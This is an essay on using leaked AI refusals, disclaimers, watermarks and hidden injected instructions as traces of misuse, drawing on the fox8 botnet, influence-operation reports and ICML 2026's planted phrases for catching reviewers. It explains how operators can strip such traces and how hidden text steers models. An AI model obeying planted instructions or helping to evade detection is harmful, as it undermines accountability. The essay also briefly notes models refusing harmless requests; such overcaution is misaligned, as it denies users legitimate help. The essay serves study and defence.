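# Should AI Refusals and Disclaimers Be Designed as Forensic Traces of Misuse?

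## How does a model's safety text end up in a bot's posts?

Automated accounts on social media sometimes publish text that their owners never meant anyone to see. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) described a network of 1,140 such accounts on Twitter (now X), which they named fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. The text it most often posted by mistake, which Menczer quoted in full in an article that Stuff (2026) republished, included the words "I cannot comply with this request as it violates OpenAI's Content Policy". A reader could infer that a language model, probably OpenAI's, had written the post, that someone had asked for content OpenAI's rules forbid, and that nobody had checked the answer before it went out under an invented person's name. The reader could not tell who had made the request.

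A *refusal* is a reply in which a model declines a request, usually because a policy forbids it. A *disclaimer* is a caution or self-description that a model adds to an answer, such as a statement that it is an AI. The *operator* is the person or group running the automated accounts. A *leak* occurs when an account publishes text that the operator did not mean to show. A *self-revealing post* is one whose text reveals that a model wrote it.

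*Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that researchers found fox8 through a simple Twitter search for "as an ai language model" and looked at who had posted it. Software for detecting bots and machine-written text did much worse on the same accounts. The phrase is an example of a *trace*, which is any feature of a text that shows it came from a model. The contrast raises the question of whether the companies that make models should add *built-in traces*, which are traces put there deliberately.

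### Why chatbots refuse, and why the early ones did it in the same words

A language model is a program that estimates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It produces a reply by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Most people use a model through a *provider*, the company that runs it and sells or gives access to it. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and run the model on their own machines.

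Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any text, including harmful text, so they train it further to behave like an assistant. They give it examples of good replies, then score replies it generates itself and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Refusals come out of the scoring. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explained how a team at OpenAI did it. For many forbidden requests the ideal reply is a "hard refusal": a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot comply, with little else. (For requests about self-harm they wanted something gentler, with an apology that acknowledges the user's state of mind.) A simplified version of their instructions to human graders gives 7 points to a short apology with a statement of inability, takes off a point for each fault,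 such as judgmental language, and gives 1 point to any reply that contains the forbidden content. The team broke rules like this into yes-or-no statements ("the reply contains a short apology") and had a second model estimate how probable it was that each was true. The total score in training is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the reply, $R_{\text{rm}}$ is a general score for helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are features of the reply (many of them those probabilities), and $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The same short form of reply gets the highest score for two forbidden requests even when they have nothing in common.

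The rule fixes only the form of a refusal, but there are few ways to word an apology and a statement of inability. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) lists "I cannot", "I apologize", and "I am unable" as the usual openings. In the Llama and Gemma models examined in the paper, safety training had changed the first few tokens of a reply much more than the later ones.

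The refusals of 2023 also often identified the writer as AI, which mattered more to investigators than the apology did. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier form of the same scoring, with a category for "a refusal in the desired style", and its sample replies include the phrases "as an AI language model" and "As an AI model developed by OpenAI". A hard refusal on the 2024 pattern doesn't need either phrase. Mu and colleagues give "I can't help with that" as an example of a statement of inability. It would look odd as a reply to a stranger's post, but a person could easily have typed it.

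### From the prompt to the published post

An automated account, roughly a program with a login, needs to find a post before it can write a reply. The Russian-linked operation described in OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) targeted specific posts on the messaging service Telegram, mostly in a small number of channels. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operator of a commercial influence service used Claude, Anthropic's model, to decide whether each of more than a hundred accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

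Next the program fills in a prompt, the text that instructs the model. Much of the prompt can be a template, reused for each post, that specifies who the account pretends to be, what position to take, and how long the comment should be. The program inserts the target post into this template. Bad Grammar's operators used English prompts to request comments in the voices of invented Americans from both sides of politics, and Russian prompts to request comments on set themes.

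The program then sends the prompt to the provider through an API, an interface that lets one program use another without a person typing, and receives text in return. Some operators request many texts at once. In February 2026, OpenAI described an operator who had ChatGPT write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a newer case, in which one person in Bangladesh had a script, fake_news_3.py, that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image prompts.

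The last step is publication. The Bangladeshi operator converted the stories to audio and video and used a second script to schedule the videos on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic says the whole arrangement ran with "minimal human oversight".

A bot's program asks a language model for a comment and receives a refusal instead. A simple program wouldn't register this as a failure, because the provider responded and the text is neither empty nor too long to post. (The most common fox8 refusal is 236 characters, within Twitter's ordinary limit of 280.) So the program posts it. A person reading the text would have noticed the refusal, but the account was automated so that nobody would have to review its posts.

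When a person reads the model's reply, a refusal tends to stay private. Anthropic also describes a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, whose builders used Claude to write fabricated dossiers and run about a thousand fake accounts. Claude refused several requests and at one point identified a document as material for political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. If an unattended script had received the refusals instead, it could have posted them on X.

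Researchers and providers both attribute the leaks to carelessness. Yang and Menczer blamed the lack of a suitable filter, which an operator could add with simple keyword matching. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) cites refusals published on social media and websites as its example of human error among the operators it had caught. Influence operations still receive refusals that they could post by mistake. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for an operation that wanted to post them.

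### What leaks

Refusals are only part of what escapes. The leaked text falls into five kinds, though a single post can belong to more than one.

- Refusals. Most of the self-revealing fox8 posts were refusals to write harmful content. Others declined to give investment advice or predict stock prices.
- Statements of inability. Some fox8 accounts told other users that they could not browse Twitter or open specific tweets. No policy forbade the request. The operator had asked for something the model had no means of doing.
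- Knowledge-cutoff notices. A model learns from text collected up to some date, and for the original GPT-4 nearly all of it ended in September 2021. A bot whose job is to comment on the day's news can therefore draw a reply that the model knows nothing after that date.
- Repeated instructions. In October 2026 a blogger, friga, in *The Only Comment on My Post About Reviewing AI Was a Bot*, described a comment that consisted of a prompt: write one or two casual sentences, start with a lowercase letter, react to the video, no links, no em dash. The blog post had no video.
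- The model naming itself. One fox8 account remarked cheerfully that, as an AI language model, it did not have to pay taxes.

The Bad Grammar message that Quartz printed combines several of these. It opened with "As an AI language model" and revealed part of the operator's prompt by naming the role it declined to play, a 57-year-old Jewish character called Ethan Goldstein.

Refusals are safety text in the strict sense. Statements of inability can reasonably be counted as safety text too, since they keep a user from relying on something the model cannot do, and so, arguably, can cutoff notices. A stray prompt is the operator's own writing, and it may not have passed through a model at all, because a program that publishes the wrong variable would produce the same comment. The joke about taxes is worded like a disclaimer but doesn't warn anyone about anything.

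The phrase that exposed fox8, "As an AI language model," appeared in refusals, statements of inability and small talk. This matters for any plan to redesign refusals, because the phrase made posts easy to find whether or not they contained a refusal.

### Model, customer, misuse

A self-revealing post is good evidence that a model wrote the text, but not of which customer requested it or whether the use was a misuse.

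The phrase "as an AI language model" is good evidence that a model wrote the text, because people do not normally describe themselves that way. But it doesn't show that a bot posted the text. When Yang and Menczer checked a sample of accounts that had posted the phrase, about three quarters seemed to belong to people sharing replies that ChatGPT had written.

A post containing a standard refusal reveals almost nothing about which customer triggered it, because the refusal reads the same for everyone. A provider is better placed to identify the customer if it keeps a record of what it generated for each account. OpenAI connected Bad Grammar to Telegram by matching public comments with texts that the network had generated using its models. But a provider may not know where to look, and OpenAI concedes that it does not always know how content from its products is distributed. Someone has to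 match the post that the public sees with the request that the provider sees. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider has the request.

Whether a model's text is being misused depends on what the operator is doing with it. A refusal suggests that the request ran into a policy, but models also refuse harmless requests. An early version of GPT-4, asked where to find cheap cigarettes, replied that it could not give out information on obtaining "illegal or harmful products". A shop that lets a model answer its customers could accidentally send out the same apology as a propagandist. Models also comply with plenty of harmful requests, as when the Bangladeshi script obtained at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Most of the signs that made fox8 look malicious were outside the wording of its posts: its accounts used stolen photographs, followed one another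 in a dense cluster, and linked to the same three suspicious websites.

### Accident and design

The fox8 refusals worked as evidence partly because nobody had designed them for that purpose. OpenAI had trained its model to give them to the person making the request, and a careless operator had no particular reason to think an investigator might search for them. A built-in trace would lose that advantage once operators learned of it, from the maker's announcement or from their own output, because they would then know what to remove.

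The accident exposed people who published replies without reading them, and it added nothing to the answers other users received. A trace built into ordinary answers would appear in an honest user's cover letter as well as in a propagandist's comment. However, a trace confined to refusals can only catch operators whose requests a model refuses.

A model's maker could deliberately make its text easier to trace by choosing a phrase that people almost never write, placing it in answers as well as refusals, and perhaps varying it by customer so that a public post could be linked to an account. Such a marker might also give investigators a less biased sample than accidental leaks do. Yang and Menczer warned that malicious prompts are more likely than others to produce self-revealing replies, so the leaks they collected probably overstate how much of the botnet's output was hostile. Similarly,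 friga noticed that the bot behind the stray prompt was discovered only because it malfunctioned, and that a working version would have left one casual sentence ending in a question, which the blogger would have answered.

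## What have leaked refusals and disclaimers exposed so far?

The fox8 botnet is still the best-documented case of leaked safety text leading investigators to a network of fake accounts. Yang and Menczer, who credit two Twitter users with the idea, searched all tweets posted between 1 October 2022 and 23 April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model". That period covers ChatGPT's first five months. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

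### From a phrase to a botnet

Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 of those accounts by hand, and 76 looked like people and 24 like bots that used a language model. This suggests that about 24% of the accounts the phrase flagged were bots, a share called the search's *precision*. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 17% to 33%. The labels are also uncertain, since the text reads so naturally that even a careful annotator can't be sure. Precision was probably also lower because many people were sharing ChatGPT's answers while it was a novelty.

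While checking the accounts, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like ones kept linking to the same three websites, fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Of the 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase, 1,140 linked to at least one of these sites, and the paper counts the other 7,972 as outside the botnet. The journal version, published in May 2024, also gives the figure of 1,140.

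The evidence that one operator ran these accounts came mostly from their domains, followers and replies, rather than from the phrase. Two of the domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third a day later. All three resolved to the same IP address and showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software. The average account had 74 followers, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts, and these numbers varied much less from account to account than ordinary follower counts do. Replies linked 0.2% of pairs of fox8 accounts, about 12 times the rate among the other accounts in the search results (0.016%).

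So the phrase supplied a lead, and the shared links supplied most of the proof. It was a very good lead for so little effort, since one query narrowed all of Twitter to 9,112 accounts. But a lead like this doesn't always identify an operator. If 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots, that is about 2,200, and only 1,140 of those belonged to fox8. Roughly a thousand other likely bots (between 400 and 1,900, given the small sample) had leaked the same phrase, and the study didn't trace them to any operator.

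The purpose-built tools did worse. Botometer, a bot detector from the same research group, scores an account from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and contacts. With a cutoff of 2.5, its *recall*, the share of bots it catches, was close to zero, which isn't very surprising because its makers trained it before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even to posts with text that openly identified them as AI-written.

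OpenAI's own text classifier showed more promise at first. It gave the self-revealing posts high scores, and Yang and Menczer found that an account's average score separated fox8 from a set of known human accounts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). But when they applied the same cutoff, 52.7, to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the classifier labelled 815 of them as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that seemed suspicious, which makes a precision of 24% look respectable by comparison. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60.

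### How often do bots leak?

Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each fox8 account and found 1,205 self-revealing posts among them. They sorted these by what the operator seemed to have asked for:

| Request behind the post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 | 81.3% |
| Something beyond the model's abilities, such as opening a tweet | 148 | 12.3% |
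| Other forbidden content, such as investment advice | 49 | 4.1% |
| Positive content | 23 | 1.9% |
| Anything else | 5 | 0.4% |

About 85% of the posts came from requests that broke a policy. A search confined to policy refusals would have missed the other 176.

The accounts had posted an average of 149.6 tweets each, or about 170,500 in total. The 1,205 self-revealing posts are 0.7% of that. The true share is at least this high, because the researchers collected no more than 200 tweets per account and therefore fewer than 170,500 overall. Leaving out retweets and quotes, which made up about 38% of the average account's activity and mostly repeat other people's words, raises the share to roughly 1.1%.

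The fox8 rate of about one leak in 140 posts can't be assumed to hold for bots in general, because every fox8 account is in the data because it leaked at least once. The search would have missed an account with the same operator and the same three links if it had never leaked. With 1,140 accounts selected this way, we would expect about 1,140 leaks even if leaking were very rare, and the actual count was only slightly higher.

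A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that every account in a botnet posts 150 times and that every post has the same small chance of being a leak. The number of leaks per account then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with some mean $\lambda$, and the accounts that leaked at least once have an average of

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

leaks each. For fox8 this average was 1,205/1,140, or about 1.06, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.11$. That is one leak in every 1,300 posts or so. Only about 11% of accounts would ever have leaked, and the whole botnet would have had nearly 11,000 accounts. Real accounts don't post or leak this evenly, so nobody should take 11,000 as an estimate of fox8's size. But the same 1,205 posts are compatible with a leak rate about nine times lower than 0.7%. For an operator who checks the output, the rate could be zero.

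### Influence operations, and a forged leak

Fox8 mostly promoted cryptocurrency, but leaked refusals have also turned up in political operations. On 30 May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations over three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by the Israeli company STOIC. The announcement listed published refusals among the operators' mistakes. One of the Russian operations was Bad Grammar. Leaked text also appeared in two operations that used open-weight models: the CopyCop websites and a network of X accounts that Clemson University researchers tracked.

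It's less clear that refusals led anyone to the five operations, and they look more like corroborating evidence. OpenAI credits its own AI-powered tools, along with information from other companies and outside researchers.

None of the five had much of an audience, and OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on a scale of reach from 1 to 6. Fox8's reach is harder to judge. Menczer wrote in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs* (2026) that its accounts had gained significant numbers of followers and influence, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 74 followers, nearly a fifth of them other fox8 bots. Perhaps operators who post refusals are careless about everything else too, or perhaps most operations are small, whether or not they leak refusals.

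A leaked message can also be fake. On 18 June 2024, a post on X that went viral appeared to expose a Russian troll account by showing an error message indicating that the account's credits for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had run out. According to OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024), the message could not have come from the company's models, and the activity probably originated in the United States. However, OpenAI also found that the same account had used its models for earlier posts, apparently to bait controversy.

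Anyone can type a refusal, so one leaked message is weak evidence when somebody might gain from appearing to be caught or from framing an opponent. Fox8 was a much stronger case, partly because 1,140 accounts made the same mistake and shared a set of websites.

### Where a leak is enough to act on

On social media, a leaked phrase needs a lot of supporting evidence to show misuse. Academic journals and Wikipedia have rules about machine-written text itself, so a leaked phrase there can provide most of the evidence needed to show misuse.

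Academic publishers broadly agree that authors must declare any use of AI in writing a paper. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) looked for authors who hadn't. Glynn searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "certainly, here are" and "don't have access to real-time", added cases from a list kept by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, and read each result in context. The first 500 documents were 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. About a fifth of them came from major publishers.

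Only 8.6% of these papers contained a statement that the writer was a language model, the feature that exposed fox8. Nearly half (49.0%) mentioned a knowledge cutoff or last update, and 31.8% had some version of "Certainly, here is". In 58 papers, the authors had copied "Regenerate response", the label on a button in early versions of ChatGPT. The difference from fox8 makes sense because asking for an introduction to a paper on lithium batteries breaks no policy, so the leaked text is a caution about the model's knowledge or just a polite opening phrase.

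Two of the "Regenerate response" cases show that readers can conclude little about misuse from the phrase alone. In one, the authors explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English in newly added passages and had forgotten to delete the phrase. In the other, the phrase appeared in the reference list of a *PLOS ONE* paper. The editors checked the whole list, found that 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist, and retracted the paper. Glynn points out that slightly more careful copying might have kept the invented references hidden permanently.

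Some of the leaks may also have exposed false publication dates. About 7% of the documents were dated before 2022, too early for anyone to have used ChatGPT. Glynn kept these in the collection unless a reputable index confirmed the date, because unscrupulous publishers can falsify it.

Exposure had few consequences. Publishers corrected or withdrew 15 of the 500 documents, fully retracting six, and some made their changes without public notice. Of the five papers that were formally corrected but not retracted, only one ended up complying with its publisher's policy on declaring AI use. Finding more traces wouldn't fix this, because these were already about as visible as a trace can be.

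404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that in August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule letting administrators quickly delete certain AI-generated articles. Deletion ordinarily takes a seven-day discussion. An article can qualify for quick deletion in either of two ways. The first, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, is by containing text in which a chatbot is plainly answering its user, such as "Here is your article about…". The editors who wrote the rule reasoned that a person who submits such text hasn't proofread it.

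Wikipedia's rule against submitting unreviewed machine text is deliberately narrow. According to the site's page on signs of AI writing, the rule covers only the most objective signs, and editors shouldn't simply remove the signs, since this could make the deeper problems harder to detect. An administrator doesn't have to work out who the submitter is, which model they used or whether they meant any harm, because submitting the unreviewed text is itself the violation.

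A leaked phrase suits such a rule because it shows that nobody read the text properly, whereas a deliberate trace that survived careful editing would show only that a model was involved.

### Do the searches still find much?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has been looking for AI-written sites since 2023. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* describes its early method, in which analysts entered phrases that chatbots commonly produce into several search engines and a media monitoring platform, then used text classification to check the results. By June 2023, they had found more than 125 sites in 10 languages, according to The Star's *AI chatbots have been used to create hundreds of news websites* (2023). The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* later reported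 a count of 966.

On 12 March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) put the total at 3,006 sites, more than double the figure of a year before, with 300 to 500 new ones appearing each month. A detector from Pangram Labs now flags sites where a substantial portion of the content appears to be AI-generated, and analysts then review the results to remove sites flagged wrongly. The criteria for this service don't include leaked phrases.

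NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), requires strong evidence that a site publishes without significant human oversight, and gives chatbot error messages in numerous articles as an example. Leaked phrases, once the way to find these sites, are now one way to show that lack of oversight.

Even the detector may be finding only a small share of the sites that exist. In July, Jordaan (2026) reported in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that there were more than 15,000 French sites alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. The two lists may well count different things, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

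The gap in scholarly publishing looks larger still. Liang et al. (2025) used shifts in word frequency to estimate how much of the literature language models had modified, with figures of up to 22% for computer science papers. This kind of estimate describes a whole body of papers and can't identify individual cases of misuse. Many of the modified papers would involve no misuse, as a model may only have polished the prose. Still, 500 documents with leaked phrases is a very small number compared with a share that large.

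Investigators have also found accidental traces unrelated to safety text. Nature (2026) reported on an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of the papers had at least one reference that a model had potentially invented, up from about 0.3% in 2024. Models also reuse the names of invented people. Pacifici (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reported on a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about stock names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, which appear as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors across hundreds of AI-generated documents. An author who deleted every "Certainly, here is" could easily miss these traces.

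Wikipedia went further than its deletion rule in March 2026, when it banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for copyediting one's own writing. Under the procedure on its page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, an editor who wants to restore removed text may first have to check that its sources support it and rewrite it.

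The yield has probably fallen partly because chatbots now produce less of the text that used to leak. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* reports that in a 2025 NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots declined none of the test prompts about the news, compared with 31% a year earlier. The change came as chatbots began to answer questions in real time, and a chatbot that can look up today's news has less reason to mention its training cutoff. Refusals haven't disappeared for every kind of request, and in 2026 OpenAI's models were still refusing to write personal attacks for an influence operation.

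Outside researchers can no longer run the search on X. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, soon after the fox8 study, and Menczer says researchers no longer have the data they need to detect this kind of manipulation. The failure to find another case like fox8 is therefore weak evidence that operators have become careful. Some probably have, but others may be posting refusals that researchers can't find.

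## What forms could a deliberate trace take, and has one been tested?

The fox8 refusals became evidence by chance. A provider could create such traces deliberately by putting the same phrase in every refusal, wording refusals differently for each customer, training its model to give a set reply to a known challenge text, or adding a statistical pattern to everything the model writes. The best field test of anything similar comes from academic peer review, where conference organisers hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who were using a model against the rules.

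### Four designs

A *planted phrase* is a rare phrase that someone makes a model include in order to recognise its output. In the simplest design, the provider announces one phrase and trains its model to put it in every refusal. That would give investigators a replacement for "as an AI language model", which newer refusals can leave out.

A refusal could also identify the customer. Each request arrives with a key that belongs to a particular account, so the provider can tell whose request its model refused. The provider's software could then vary the wording by customer without changing the meaning, giving one "I'm sorry" and another "I apologise". The refusal would look ordinary to everyone else, but the provider could use a list of codes to trace the wording to the account.

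An investigator can use a *challenge text* without waiting for the operator to make a mistake. The provider publishes a string of characters and trains its model to answer with a fixed sentence, perhaps a statement that it is an AI, whenever the string appears in its input. Someone who suspects an account then replies to one of its posts with the string. If the account's program passes replies to the model and publishes the model's answers unfiltered, the fixed sentence will appear as a reply and show that a model is writing for the account.

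A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector with the right key can find. Of the four designs, only watermarking routinely marks ordinary answers.

| Design | Who can read it | What it shows | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in every refusal | Anyone who can search the posts | A model wrote the text | A simple keyword filter |
| Refusal wording coded by customer | The provider | A model wrote the text, and which account asked for it | Rewording the refusal, or discarding all refusals |
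| Set reply to a challenge text | Anyone who sends the challenge | A model is answering at that moment | Deleting the challenge from incoming text, or never showing the model other people's posts |
| Watermark over all output | Whoever has the key | A model wrote the text, and which customer asked for it if each has a separate key | Heavy rewording, very short posts, or a model with no watermark |

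None of these traces shows misuse. Even a customer code identifies only an account, which the operator may have stolen or opened under a false name.

Anyone can type a public phrase or a known reply, so both designs are easy to forge. A coded refusal is harder to invent but just as easy to copy. If an honest customer shared a coded refusal online, a bot could republish it and make that customer look guilty.

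### Fitting a customer number into a refusal

A provider with a million customers needs a million refusals that it can tell apart. Since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$, a code of 20 bits is enough. Suppose that a refusal has several slots, such as the apology, the statement of inability, the reason, the offer of other help and the closing words, and that the provider has 16 interchangeable wordings for each. One slot carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so five slots carry 20:

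$$16^5 = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

Customer number 700,000, for example, is 10, 10, 14, 6, 0 in base 16. That customer's refusals would always use wording 10 for the apology, wording 10 for the statement of inability, wording 14 for the reason and so on, with the wordings numbered from zero.

A million of this code's 1,048,576 combinations, about 95%, are assigned to customers, so an operator who changes a single slot will nearly always produce an innocent customer's code. The usual remedy is to add check digits, like the last digit of a payment card number. With three more slots and a suitable error-correcting code, such as a Reed–Solomon code, changing up to three slots cannot turn one customer's code into another's.

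Eight slots are a lot to fit into the brief refusals that OpenAI's 2024 instructions asked for, though, and it may be hard to find sixteen natural-sounding ways to apologise. *SemTrace* (2026), which spreads a secret code over the content of a machine-written review, gives some idea of how much text such a code needs. It uses 12 positions in reviews of 400 to 1,200 words, and scores a review against its assigned code only if at least 8 of the 12 are readable.

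Repetition could make up for some of this. The fox8 accounts published about a thousand refusals on policy grounds. If the operator had generated them all through one OpenAI account, they would have contained the same code. OpenAI could then have recovered the code from partly edited copies by taking the most common wording in each slot.

### The trade-off between searching and deleting

Researchers found fox8 by searching Twitter for five words, and an operator can filter out posts containing the same words. If a provider advertises its phrase more widely, more people can search for it, but more operators also know to delete it. A public phrase would therefore mostly catch operators who don't check their output.

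If the provider keeps the trace secret, an operator can't write a rule that targets it, although a rule that discards everything resembling a refusal would still work. Outside researchers can't search for a secret trace either, so they would have to send suspicious posts to the provider and trust its answer. The provider could offer a public page that checks text for the trace, but an operator could also use it to edit a post until the trace was gone. Restricting the page to vetted researchers would help, but then nobody else could check the evidence.

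A provider could also change its phrase every month and publish the old one afterwards. Researchers could then search past posts for a phrase that operators hadn't known about when they posted. I expect this to work only for a while, because an operator who collected a few dozen refusals from the same month would probably notice the repeated words.

The peer-review test went further by using a different phrase for each document, so a filter for one phrase won't work on the next document. But the searcher has to know which phrase to expect in which text. That is easy for a conference that prepares every document itself and hard for someone searching strangers' posts.

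### What a mark on refusals leaves out

A mark on refusals would appear only when the model declines a request, so the harmful posts it agrees to write would be unmarked. In fox8's case, policy refusals made up about 0.6% of roughly 170,500 posts, so over 99% of the botnet's output would have been unmarked even if every refusal had contained a perfect trace. The false stories that Claude wrote for the Bangladeshi operator would also have had no mark.

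This is less damaging than it sounds if the aim is to find accounts, since one marked post is enough to bring an account's other posts under suspicion. How often that happens depends heavily on how often the model refuses. If a model refuses a share $r$ of an account's requests and the account publishes every answer, the chance of at least one marked post among $n$ is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The chance of at least one refusal in 150 posts is about 78% if the model refuses one request in 100, and 1.5% if it refuses one in 10,000. An operator who tests prompts before launching the accounts, and keeps the ones the model accepts, lowers the chance towards the second figure. Changes in the models can also lower it, as when chatbots stopped declining NewsGuard's test prompts about the news.

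So a refusal mark targets operators who ask for openly forbidden things and don't read the answers. It would miss a propagandist who politely asks for a slanted news story. Catching the propagandist would require a trace in ordinary answers, which is the kind the peer-review test used.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest conferences in its field. In 2026 it received 24,661 papers, which 17,886 reviewers assessed. Many reviewers were also authors, because the conference requires some authors to review other papers.

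ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The strict policy banned it. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require that only reviewers under the strict policy handle their paper.

The organisers then tested whether strict-policy reviewers kept to the rule, using a method described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added hidden text to the paper's PDF with instructions for a model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would submit a review containing both phrases. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

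Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tried this on leading models, and most followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Similarly, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini followed the hidden text 78% of the time when given 100 altered papers.

The phrases turned up in 795 strict-policy reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers had assigned the strict policy only to people who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine, so all 506 had agreed not to use a model. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it. The conference deleted the 795 reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 reviewers responsible for them were among those caught. Fifty-one people had used a model in more than half of their reviews,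 and the conference removed them as reviewers.

ICML could act on the phrases because it had evidence that botnet investigators usually lack. The phrases showed that a model had contributed to the review, the conference's records showed who had submitted it, and the reviewer had agreed to a policy that prohibited using a model this way. Without that agreement, the phrases were much weaker evidence of a violation. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the test flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 strict-policy reviews and 2.9% of roughly 34,000 permissive ones. The conference took no action over the permissive reviews. Some of those reviewers may have broken their own policy, but others could have picked up the phrases while using a model to polish their writing, which was allowed.

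### Why a false accusation was so unlikely

The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the strict-policy reviews at one in 10,000. That is surprisingly low for a test on tens of thousands of texts, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about how people write.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, who worked on the paper, later became ICML's scientific integrity chair. An ordinary detector looks for features that are common in machine-written text and rare in human text. Its error rate is an average over past writers, so it may repeatedly flag a person who happens to write like a model. Human style also changes, partly because people read so much machine-written text.

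Rao and colleagues avoid the problem by making the phrase random. Let $W$ be the set of candidate phrases and let $w^*$ be the one that the organisers draw, with every phrase equally likely. Suppose that a person writes a review without a model, and that it happens to contain some set $V$ of the candidate phrases. The person knew nothing about the draw, so the chance that the review contains the drawn phrase is

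$$P(w^* \in V) = \frac{|V|}{|W|}$$

If the organisers ignore every review that contains more than $k$ candidates, the chance of wrongly flagging a review (a *false positive*) is at most $k/|W|$. If the phrase has to appear at a fixed place, such as the start of the review, the chance is at most $1/|W|$, because only one candidate can be there. These bounds hold for every writer, however odd or machine-like their prose.

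A conference also has to worry about the whole batch, because a small risk repeated 50,000 times may not be small. Rao and colleagues therefore control the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false positive among all the reviews. Let $N$ be the total number of times that candidate phrases appear in the reviews, counting each phrase once per review. If people wrote all the reviews, then adding up the individual risks gives

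$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le \frac{N}{|W|}$$

If $N$ is too large, the organisers set aside some reviews or phrases until the bound is low enough. They do this before looking at which phrases they drew, so the guarantee still holds.

In one experiment, the candidates were 109,989 made-up citations, each combining a common American surname with a year. The test set included 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed. Those reviews contained an average of 0.032 candidates each, or about 320 in total, so the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them is at most 320/109,989, or about 0.3%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. To keep the overall risk under 5%, each review's risk would have to be below about 1 in 200,000. Even a review with a single candidate has a risk of 1 in 109,989, so the correction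 would prevent the organisers from flagging anyone.

The candidates need to be rare as well as numerous. Rao and colleagues also tried 1,000 uncommon technical terms, but 99.8% of the 2021 reviews contained at least one of them. With the family-wise error rate held to 1%, the team could not identify any of the 100 machine-written reviews they had mixed in by using these terms, whereas they identified all 100 by using made-up citations.

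ICML's use of two phrases per paper instead of one greatly reduces the expected number of false positives. If a human-written review contained, say, seven of the 170,000 phrases by coincidence, the chance that both drawn phrases were among them would be $(7/170{,}000)^2$. Over 53,000 reviews, that gives about 0.00009 expected false positives, very near the organisers' figure. With only one phrase per paper, there would be about two.

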